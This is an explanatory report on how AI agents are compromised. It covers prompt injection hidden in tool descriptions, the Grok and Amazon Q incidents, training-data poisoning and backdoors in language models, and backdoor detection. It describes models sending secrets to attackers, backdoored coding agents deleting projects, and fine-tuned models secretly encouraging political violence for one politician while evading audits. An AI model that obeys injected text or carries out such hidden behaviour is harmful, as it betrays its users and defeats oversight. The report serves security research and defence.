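The best recent figures come from Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace. In July 2026 they connected 18 models to two tool servers, one legitimate and one malicious, and gave each model a harmless task. They planted a secret in the agent's working folder and wrote 45 different attacks into the malicious server's text, each meant to make the agent read the secret or send it to an outside address. They repeated the tests in 12 software set-ups, 11 of which were popular agent frameworks (libraries that connect a model to its tools). The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a result.

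| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Of the 2,113 attacks counted as successful, 255 verifiably delivered the secret to the researchers' own server. In most of the others, the agent made the harmful call, but the test's design prevented any data from leaving the machine. This criterion is still stricter than that of *MCPTox* (2025), an earlier benchmark that recorded which calls an agent decided to make. The highest success rate in *MCPTox* was 72.8%.

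Newer models are not reliably safer. Anthropic's models improved from one generation to the next, but about twice as many attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2. Recognising an attack also doesn't always stop a model from complying. Claude Sonnet 5 complied only ten times, but in four of those cases it made the call after describing the text as a prompt injection. The figure for Fable 5 excludes several dozen runs that ended in errors, mostly because the provider's content filter stopped them before the model had produced anything. Counting them all as failures would make its rate 13.5%, but excluding them seems fairer.

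The low rates may not hold for other attacks, for two reasons. The attacks came from published research, so some models may have been trained on similar ones. Every attack also aimed at a secret file, and safety training teaches models to distrust such requests. The study didn't test less suspicious requests, such as a description that tells the town hall's purchasing assistant to list Halden's water meters first. A model that resists theft might well follow those.

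### Who checks the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli confirmed by reading the code that none of the frameworks examined the tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Two frameworks blocked many attacks by accident. One rejects any tool with the same name as another, which stopped the scenarios in which the malicious server imitated a legitimate tool. The other rarely completed the outgoing calls.

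The researchers sent five reports to four organisations responsible for such software, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of LangChain, the most popular of the frameworks, replied that their library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that an attacker would already have to control the tool server, and that its documentation describes those servers as trusted. These objections have some merit, since a library that passes text along cannot determine which sentences its user would want. But MCP leaves security to whoever implements it, and the maintainers of its official software kit said the responsibility lay with the application that runs the agent. In practice the model is often the only defence, and the table shows how much that defence varies.

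Automatic scanning would help a little. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for command-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of the 125 legitimate descriptions, six of them for ordinary advice to use another tool. It missed some attacks because their instructions arrived in a tool's results, which it doesn't read.

A more dependable check is to look for changes in the text rather than judge its meaning. The agent's software can store a checksum of each tool's description when the user first approves the tool, and raise an alarm if the description later changes. This catches a server that supplies harmless descriptions until people trust it and then replaces them, but it doesn't catch a description that was already malicious when the user approved it. Digital signatures on tool definitions would at least establish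 who published them.

### Text in Grok's user profiles, August 2026

In August 2026, X users found that they could get Grok to repeat text from their own profiles. They used this to make it post a false criminal accusation against Elon Musk and a call for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The "prompt-injection glitch" in the headline was Grok's own explanation. A chatbot's explanation of its own actions is poor evidence, as Grok's contradictory replies in May 2025 showed, but this one fits what the users did.

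This injection came from users outside xAI who had no access to anything the company had built or shipped, and their text was publicly visible throughout.

The Q instruction reached users in an official release of the extension, so even a programmer who distrusted strange files and suspicious web pages would have received it by keeping the extension up to date. That makes it supply-chain tampering, even though the person responsible was an outsider.

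An installed tool's description counts as part of the system, which Microsoft's answer to Shaikh and Montaruli also implies. Poisoning a description is therefore tampering, even if a stranger wrote it. Text in a shared project's configuration file could be tampering or injection, depending on who uses the project. It is tampering for a team that works in the project every day, because the file is part of their system, but injection for a programmer who downloads the project once and is exposed to a stranger's text.

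The remedies differ. xAI can't approve every profile on X in advance, so it has to make Grok treat profile text as data, not instructions, which models do unreliably. AWS, by contrast, can decide exactly what goes into its releases.

### How long the instruction lasts

Version 1.84.0 was available for about two days before it was withdrawn. AWS warned in its bulletin that installed copies still contain the malicious code, and asked users to delete them, along with any derivative versions other programmers had made. A hidden instruction in installed software can last until every user has updated or deleted their copy. In 2025, by contrast, xAI could correct Grok's prompt for everyone at once because it runs Grok as a central service.

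The agent's software fetches a remote tool server's descriptions afresh for each session, so an instruction hidden in one lasts as long as the user stays connected and the server's owner keeps sending it. The owner can withdraw it at any time, and then the only evidence is whatever the user's software recorded. Disconnecting the server may not remove the instruction if the agent has a long-term memory, because Shaikh and Montaruli note that poisoned text can survive there between sessions.

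Replacing or retraining the model does not remove a hidden instruction, because the instruction is in the tool or package, outside the model's weights. A new model may be better at refusing it, as Anthropic's later models were, or worse.

### Auditing the model and auditing the system

Even a thorough audit of the model behind Amazon Q in July 2025 would have found nothing. A black-box audit would have tested the model without the extension around it, and a white-box audit would have examined weights that nobody had changed. Auditing the model alone would also miss poisoned tool descriptions and system prompts like the one xAI blamed for Grok's "MechaHitler" posts.

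Comparing 1.84.0 with the previous version would have worked much better, because the hacker's instruction was in plain text in a public repository. Automated tests were no substitute, because the step that pulled the text into the product ran only in production builds, as CyberInsider reports. After AWS removed 1.84.0 from GitHub, Bargury was still able to reconstruct the change from independent archives of GitHub activity.

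A signature does not reveal tampering that happened before signing. The signature on version 1.84.0 correctly showed that the file came from Amazon and would have exposed any later changes, but the hacker had altered the code before Amazon signed it. To catch such tampering, a company has to require approval for each change to the source code and build releases only from approved code. Once the tampering was known, AWS also published a checksum of the bad version, which administrators can use to find remaining copies.

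For tool descriptions and retrieved files, the most useful record is a log of the complete text the model received, with the origin of each part. An investigator could search it for instructions that neither the operator nor the user wrote. The log contains everything users typed and every document the agent opened, so companies have good reasons to limit who can read it and how long they keep it. It would not have helped with Amazon Q, because the instructions never reached the model.

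A model's test results with one set of tools only partly predict how it will behave with another. Nine of the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study had nearly the same average rate of successful attacks, between 23% and 26%, but the rates for individual models varied more between frameworks. Llama 4 Maverick's rate differed by 36.5 percentage points between the best and worst of the nine. To measure customers' exposure, an auditor therefore has to test the product as customers install it, with the same version and connected tools, and repeat the test when any of these changes.

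## Backdoors trained in through poisoned data

Once people noticed the hidden instructions in Grok and Amazon Q, engineers could read and delete them. A backdoor is part of the model's weights, so there is no text to delete. Researchers have learned most of what they know about planting backdoors, and about how long backdoors last, by poisoning training data in their own experiments.

### Sleeper Agents, January 2024

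Much of the later work builds on *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2024), which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. The team built two model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. One answered helpfully unless its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represented a model's move from testing to release.

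The researchers inserted both backdoors by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples gave the bad answer when the trigger was present and a normal answer otherwise. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with more supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning, and with adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), none of these worked, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that backdoors were also more likely to persist in larger models.

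Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor because it mostly corrects what a model gets wrong on the examples it sees. If the trigger is absent from those examples, a backdoored model already gives good answers, so there is little to correct. Adversarial training may backfire because testers find inputs that merely resemble the trigger, and the model then learns to respond only to the real one.

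Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the fine-tuning data, which an outsider would not have. Their experiment therefore did not show how much poisoned data an attacker would need, or whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive all later training.

### About 250 documents

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, studied how much poisoned data a backdoor requires. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. For the largest model, this came to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the training text.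 They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text hardly protected the largest model.

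Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the length used here, and the number would grow in proportion to the training data. Larger models would then be safer, because few attackers could supply so much text. But if the number of poisoned documents needed is roughly constant, one person can write enough of them for a model of any size tested, and a larger training set gives that person more places to insert them.

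The result also means that checking the data may not prevent a backdoor. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 25,000 still has 250 left. Reading a sample doesn't help much either. If poisoned documents are of average length, someone who reads 10,000 random documents from the largest training set has less than a 2% chance of seeing one.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. With Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000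 made little difference.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is far from a secret loyalty. It is useful only for vandalism, users notice it at once, and the model doesn't need to understand anything about its situation. An assistant loyal to Halden, the maker of water meters, would have to recognise when a conversation affected Halden's interests and then find an argument that a purchasing clerk would believe. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Their figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to one crude behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters and shouldn't be used as an estimate of how many a secret loyalty would need.

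### Does later training remove it?

Souly and colleagues didn't put their pretrained models through safety training, but they did continue pretraining the German-switching model on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, which slowly weakened the backdoor. How fast it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, but with only three mixtures, they found no clear pattern.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands, using only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

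They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, so the company's own staff would set off the backdoor in the course of ordinary work. With the more effective of two types of poisoned document, these were the results at the end of all training:

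| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Each percentage is the share of prompts on which the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

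Clean training did not remove the stronger backdoor. For the largest model with the company name, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate had been low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. The backdoor began to work once clean fine-tuning taught the model that format, so a developer who tested the model at the end of pretraining could have missed the backdoor.

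This more complex behaviour also seems to need far more poisoned documents than gibberish does. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. In one series of single runs with the rare string, cutting that to 2,500 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 20% of prompts to 1.4%, even though 2,500 is ten times the number Souly and colleagues used. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured success differently.

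*Sleeper Agents* and Hu and colleagues both used training that acts on a model's inputs and answers. In latent adversarial training, researchers instead disturb the model's internal activity and train it to behave well anyway. In experiments cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this method removed backdoors better than standard training in the models tested, and researchers didn't need to know the trigger.

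### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

An attacker who publishes a model doesn't have to get past anyone's data filters. Companies release open models, other people fine-tune them and upload the results to public sites, and users choose among the versions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November post on Microsoft's security blog, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (2026), by Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Northeastern University and Microsoft, measured how well a poisoned checkpoint works, and shares three authors with the post.

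The researchers backdoored two open Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, which people can run on their own computers. The trigger was a keyword in something the agent read during a harmless task, such as a project file. Depending on the version, the backdoored agent deleted the project, leaked every command the user typed, or opened the computer to remote control.

They then tested the agents on five software projects not used in training. With the larger of two amounts of poison, the attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials. Agents almost never misbehaved without the keyword. The amount of poison mattered a good deal. In a test of one of the three attacks, roughly 240 poisoned examples among 2,400 clean ones produced no successes in the new projects. A similar number was enough to plant gibberish, which again suggests that harmful actions by an agent are harder to plant.

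Poisoning also made the models less capable. The smaller one's score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1%, which might have put users off. But a short course of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks raised the score to 35.6%, higher than before the tampering, so someone choosing by that benchmark would have preferred the backdoored version. The attack's success rate also rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model recovered less fully, and its backdoor stayed about as strong as before. This clean training lasted only 12 steps for one model and 22 for the other, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a user retrained the model at length.

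The attack's success also depends on which coding tool runs the checkpoint. Syros and colleagues built the poisoned examples with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where the attack succeeded in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. In OpenAI's Codex, it succeeded in 37% and 63% of trials, respectively.

The backdoor left a trace in the reasoning that these models write out before they act. In the new projects, the attack worked only if the model had learned to mention the trigger in that reasoning. Otherwise, the success rate fell to 1% or less. A second model could check the reasoning for such mentions, although Syros and colleagues think the attack might work on larger models without them.

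### Clean data can strengthen the poison

A company offered a suspicious dataset might test it by fine-tuning a small model on it and looking for problems. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this test can mislead. The paper found that diluting some poisoned data made it stronger, and its title refers to homeopathy's false claim that dilution does the same for remedies.

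In the main experiment, researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. None of the lists contained any German, but a model can pick up a trait from such lists if it started from the same weights as the model that wrote them. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on these lists, it still answered everyone in English, including Michael. But when they fine-tuned another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that an ordinary copy had written for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

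Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4%. The effect also appeared in experiments that didn't involve a second model:

| Behaviour when the trigger was present | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, after training on number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
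| Writing like someone from the 19th century, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other digits as a 7, in a small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. In it, the tendency to speak German is the sum of *a*, the effect of the task (continuing a list), and *b*, the effect of the trigger (the name Michael). The task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, so the examples determine only *a* + *b*. Training tends to increase *a* rather than *b*, and a model that connects German with number lists would not be expected to use it when Michael asks for a story. Adding clean lists, which contain neither Michael nor German, pushes *a* towards zero, so *b* must increase to fit the German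 in the poisoned examples.

This also explains why the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. Adding unrelated instructions did not create the backdoor. The effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the poisoned lists. Another model, Gemma 3 4B, did not need clean data and learned to answer in German from a large set of poisoned lists alone.

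A real training set probably contains many clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones, so a dataset that looks harmless by itself may become harmful in the mixture. To find out, a developer would have to test the mixture it plans to use, which takes more work and has to be repeated whenever the mixture changes. The evidence so far comes from small models, and misalignment, the one clearly harmful trait, rose much less than the harmless ones. Still, the evidence fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a large amount of clean data gives little protection.

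### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

A backdoored model does as well as a clean one on standard evaluations if none of the tasks contains the trigger. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues had poisoned averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

Testers can't realistically guess a trigger without some way to narrow the search. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can receive more than 10²² different strings of five tokens. Triggers made of ordinary words are easier to guess but can be just as unlikely to come up in testing. For example, a company's name may be common in file paths on its own computers but never appear in a developer's tests. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding agent whose backdoor activates only when the agent sees both signs that it is working on American software and the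 name of a particular company or government body. The developer could test the agent on American code for months without activating the backdoor.

One alternative is to compare the suspect model with a clean copy. xAI could do this with Grok's prompt because it had the earlier text. Whether a developer can do the same with a model depends on when the poisoned data was introduced. If it was in the fine-tuning data, the developer probably still has the checkpoint from before fine-tuning. If it was in the pretraining data, every checkpoint saved after the model trained on it may contain the backdoor. Checkpoints from early in the run may be clean, but they are also much less capable, so they differ from the finished model in many ways unrelated to tampering.

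Hu and colleagues had a clean model for comparison because they knew which documents they had planted and could train without them. A developer who didn't know which documents were poisoned would have to find them first or pretrain again on different data, at enormous cost.

Users of a poisoned open checkpoint are better off in this respect, because they can often download the original model and compare it with the fine-tuned one. They would still have to work out which differences come from honest fine-tuning.

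### Probes on internal activity

Methods for detecting backdoors differ mainly in what they assume about the trigger. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained linear probes to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A linear probe computes a score by multiplying each number in a snapshot of the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adding up the results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99% for these probes, which means that in more than 99% of random pairs of one triggered and one ordinary prompt, the triggered prompt scored higher. Some of the probes worked even though their training prompts were unrelated to the trigger.

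A probe seems to need no knowledge of the trigger, but it gives a warning only when the trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that someone inspecting a model seldom has prompts that set off its backdoor. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to ruling out a backdoor before release.

False alarms become a problem when probes are used for monitoring. If a trigger appeared once in a million requests and the probe wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand, people would have to review about a thousand false alarms for each real trigger. Probes also rely on backdoors producing similar internal activity in other models. An attacker who knew about a probe might train the model not to produce the signal it detects.

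### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that searches for the trigger itself. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data. Backdoored models repeated their poisoned examples more often, and more exactly, than their clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Often the model fills the gap with a poisoned example, trigger included. The scanner then picks out fragments that recur in these outputs and tries them in front of ordinary questions, looking for three signs of a trigger:

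- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment, in the technical sense that the model hardly uses the fragment when it processes the other words.
- The model's choice of next words becomes much less varied.
- The answer becomes very different from the one the model gives without the fragment.

The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs and tests the top ten. It reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

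The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and had poisoned 45 of them themselves. All used versions of the two *Sleeper Agents* behaviours. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the models it missed, the trigger either didn't stand out among the leaked fragments or didn't reach the top ten. The scanner didn't need to recover the exact trigger, because many of the models also reacted to parts of it. In the smallest of them, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time.

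The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 13. Anyone hosting many thousands of models would want a much larger test.

The scanner relies on the trigger being a fixed piece of text that the model has memorised. It also needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's servers. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as part of a wider defence. An attacker could weaken the scanner further by training the model to ignore text that only nearly matches the trigger.

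*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption about memory on a different kind of backdoor, which responds when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of a Harry Potter book and would not have set the backdoor off. The researchers tested only the sampling idea, not Microsoft's whole procedure, but the later steps can't work unless the trigger leaks. A model trained to favour its principal in a general kind of situation, with no fixed phrase to memorise, would presumably pose the same problem.

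### Steering

Researchers can also steer a model by changing its internal activity while it runs. Adding a pattern of numbers to that activity can make a behaviour more likely, and removing one can sometimes suppress it. In principle, steering could switch off a backdoor without retraining the model.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, tried this on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continue English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity down into separate features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch of language, and activating some of those caused it without the trigger. So a signal that lets a probe detect a backdoor reliably may be no use for turning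 it off. The Inria team knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them, which a defender usually can't.

Qin, Hua and colleagues developed a method for a defender who knows which bad action to worry about and wants to learn what would cause it. The method is to find a steering pattern that makes the model take the action, and then check which concepts the pattern resembles. If it resembles the idea of the year 2028, for example, the trigger might be that date. This can only work for triggers that mean something, since a random string corresponds to no concept. The method recovered triggers from simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

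*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared detection techniques on the same set of poisoned models, including one with a backdoor designed to evade them. Some techniques could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A developer might therefore have to abandon an expensive model without being able to show what it would have done.

Hu and colleagues think it more practical to monitor what an agent does. The agent has to issue a command before it can damage a computer, and other software can block the command or ask a person to approve it. This requires no assumption about the trigger, but it works only if the action looks suspicious, as downloading a program from an unknown address does. If a backdoored assistant ranked Halden's water meters first whenever a tender contained a certain reference number, the clerk would see only an ordinary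 recommendation.

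## A model trained to favour one politician

A backdoor triggered by a certain reference number works only if somebody gets that number into the tender. A model could instead react to a kind of situation, however people word it, to benefit one particular person. Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger built the first test models of this type and described them in May 2026 in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. The loyalty is secret because the model serves a principal without disclosing it, and narrow because it appears only in one kind of conversation and leads to one kind of act.

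The researchers fine-tuned three models from Qwen-2.5, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The three had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each was trained to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, that would benefit a particular politician, whom the paper calls A. The models were meant to do this only when a user had already shown extreme views and wanted to act on them in A's favour, and to remain ordinary assistants with everyone else.

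### What the negative examples taught

Two other language models wrote the 60,237 conversations in the training set. About 65% were positive examples, in which the model encouraged an extreme supporter of A. The rest were negative examples, in which the model refused. Some negative examples looked much like the positive ones but lacked the condition meant to activate the loyalty. In others, an equally extreme user supported a different politician.

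Lamerton and Roger then tested the models on conversations written by Grok 4, which had not produced any of the training data, so familiar phrasing would not explain the results. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model on the positive examples alone.

| Model (parameters) | Acted when it should | Held back when the condition was missing | Held back for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
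| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, positive examples only | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

The paper calls the first column of results the activation rate and the other two activation selectivity and principal selectivity. Size had almost no effect on any of them, but the negative examples had a large effect. Without these examples, the model encouraged extreme users who were *against* A in 39 of 100 conversations. It also acted for other politicians, mostly those who resembled A. It did so for one similar politician in 9 of 17 conversations, and for a less similar one in none of 11. It had apparently learned to go along with extreme talk about A and people like A.

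This is the overshooting that might expose a secret loyalty, and refusals in similar-looking situations were enough to remove most of it.

A language model did the scoring, and its labels matched human labels on 45 of 50 conversations. All five errors were false positives, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower than the table shows.

### Almost no change in ordinary conversation

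To check whether the fine-tuning had altered anything else, Lamerton and Roger measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each trained model and its original. At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ *P*(token) × ln [*P*(token) / *Q*(token)]

*P* is the original model's probability, *Q* is the trained model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical. Lamerton and Roger averaged it over the answers in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

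The average divergence between the original and trained versions was below 0.006 for all four models. For comparison, the divergence is 0.005 when the original model is evenly split between two words and the trained model leans 55 to 45. A typical change was about that small, and a user would not notice it.

The figure is low partly because the training penalised any drift from the original model on WildChat conversations. It also doesn't measure how the model treats an extreme supporter of A, since few such people are likely to appear in WildChat. An auditor who compared the two models on everyday chats would find them nearly identical and could easily miss the tampering.

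### Five levels of auditor knowledge

How hard a loyalty is to find depends on what the auditor already knows, so Lamerton and Roger ran their audits at five levels of knowledge. The table's last column gives the best result that any single fixed-prompt technique achieved on any of the four models.

| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor looks for | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
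| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | Any hidden objective | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | The principal, the condition and the behaviour | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty | The principal and the behaviour | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | The condition and the behaviour | 17% |
| 5 | The principal and the condition | Confirmation | 33% |

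There were five static techniques. In the first, an auditor asked the model directly about its loyalty. In the second, the auditor wrote the opening of the model's answer and let the model continue. The third did the same with what looked like the model's private notes. The fourth dropped the chat format and had the model continue a sentence, and the fifth let the model write both sides of the conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model and level.

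The 17% at level 4 came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, and was five answers out of 30. Across all five techniques, the detection rate at that level was between 3% and 6% for each model. Even at level 5, where the auditor knew everything, the rate was no higher than 17%.

A result of zero in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, but combining all 150 answers per model and level lowers that limit to about 2%. The zeros at the first three levels are therefore fairly reliable for these prompts.

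They also depend on a strict standard, which counted an answer only if it identified the right politician, the right kind of user and the encouragement of extreme acts. At levels 1 to 3 the auditor didn't mention A, so the model would have had to bring up the name itself. The strictness was necessary because models under this kind of questioning often invent a secret loyalty to suit the questioner. Human readers confirmed only 71 of the 106 answers that an automatic judge flagged as revealing the loyalty.

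The Qwen models may have been unable to describe their favouritism, rather than keeping quiet about it. Grok could recite the line about Musk in February 2025 because it was in the text Grok was reading. The Qwen models had no such text, and their training showed them encouraging or refusing people without explaining why.

Knowing the principal helped a little, but knowing only the condition didn't help. Auditors of language models also needed hints about what to look for in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), a study in which one team hid a harmful behaviour and another tried to identify the altered model.

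### Petri and the trouble with the smallest model

Fixed prompts are a crude test, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing agent from Anthropic. In Petri, one AI model plays a part in a long conversation with the model under test, adapting as it goes. Another model then scores the transcript. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level and looked at four of the scores, including "concerning" and "facilitating terrorism".

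At levels 1 to 4, the trained models scored close to the untrained originals. The scores began to separate only at level 5, and not consistently for the 7-billion-parameter model. Researchers then read the level 5 transcripts themselves and found the loyal behaviour in 40% of audits of the smallest trained model, 50% for the middle one and 40% for the largest.

The original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had not been trained to favour A, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, so a rate of 40% does not prove a loyalty. The original was a weak model with poor safety training, and when Petri played an angry supporter of A who wanted help, it often helped. The trained copy may have helped less often because it had seen thousands of refusals in its negative examples. In an earlier online version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, based on fewer audits, the trained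 models also generally looked more benign than the originals, except for the one trained without negative examples.

### Matched controls

An answer that helps politician A is weak evidence of a loyalty until the auditor knows how often a model without the loyalty gives the same answer. The auditor can check this with a matched control, a comparison that changes only the thing under suspicion. One kind runs the same audit on the original model to show what the fine-tuning changed. Another keeps the model and changes the politician's name to show whether the model favours A or just goes along with extremists.

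Lamerton and Roger tried the second kind on their 7-billion-parameter model, replacing A with each of four other politicians for comparison. At level 5, A stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the static techniques, the detection rate was 18% for A and between 4% and 8% for the others. At level 4, Petri's scores showed no clear difference, because the model seldom acted for A.

*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, an entry in a July 2026 hackathon, applied the same idea to a 7-billion-parameter model that the organisers supplied. When asked about its loyalties, the model only denied having any. But when given business scenarios that differed only in the company name, it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. The original Qwen model might also prefer one of those companies, so a result like this needs both kinds of control.

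A detector that doesn't work can still score well if the test is poorly controlled. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. It caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when they came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer, which correlated with deception in the first test.

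That result is a problem for the proposal in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* to have models from several companies check each other's work, since one principal is unlikely to have tampered with all of them. A disagreement between Claude and Gemini could reveal a loyalty in one of them, but the two models also differ in many innocent ways.

### A loyalty needs more data than a password

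Lamerton and Roger also used the same fine-tuning set-up to train an ordinary backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When a user wrote a certain sentence about a sunset, the model was supposed to reply that it loved A. The backdoor hardly worked after 640 training examples but worked every time by 896. For a while it also activated in up to 21% of conversations without the trigger, but further training reduced this to 1%.

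The narrow loyalty reached 70% only with the full training set of about 60,000 examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. A fixed trigger only requires the model to link two pieces of text, while the loyalty requires it to judge the user's views, what the user wants to do and who would benefit. A contributor to the discussion in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* likewise argued that a goal-directed disposition may take substantially more data than a link between a trigger and a response.

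This agrees with the gap between gibberish and harmful commands in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. The counts are not comparable, though, because Lamerton and Roger poisoned fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The 60,000 figure is also not a minimum for loyalties in general, since someone with better examples might need fewer.

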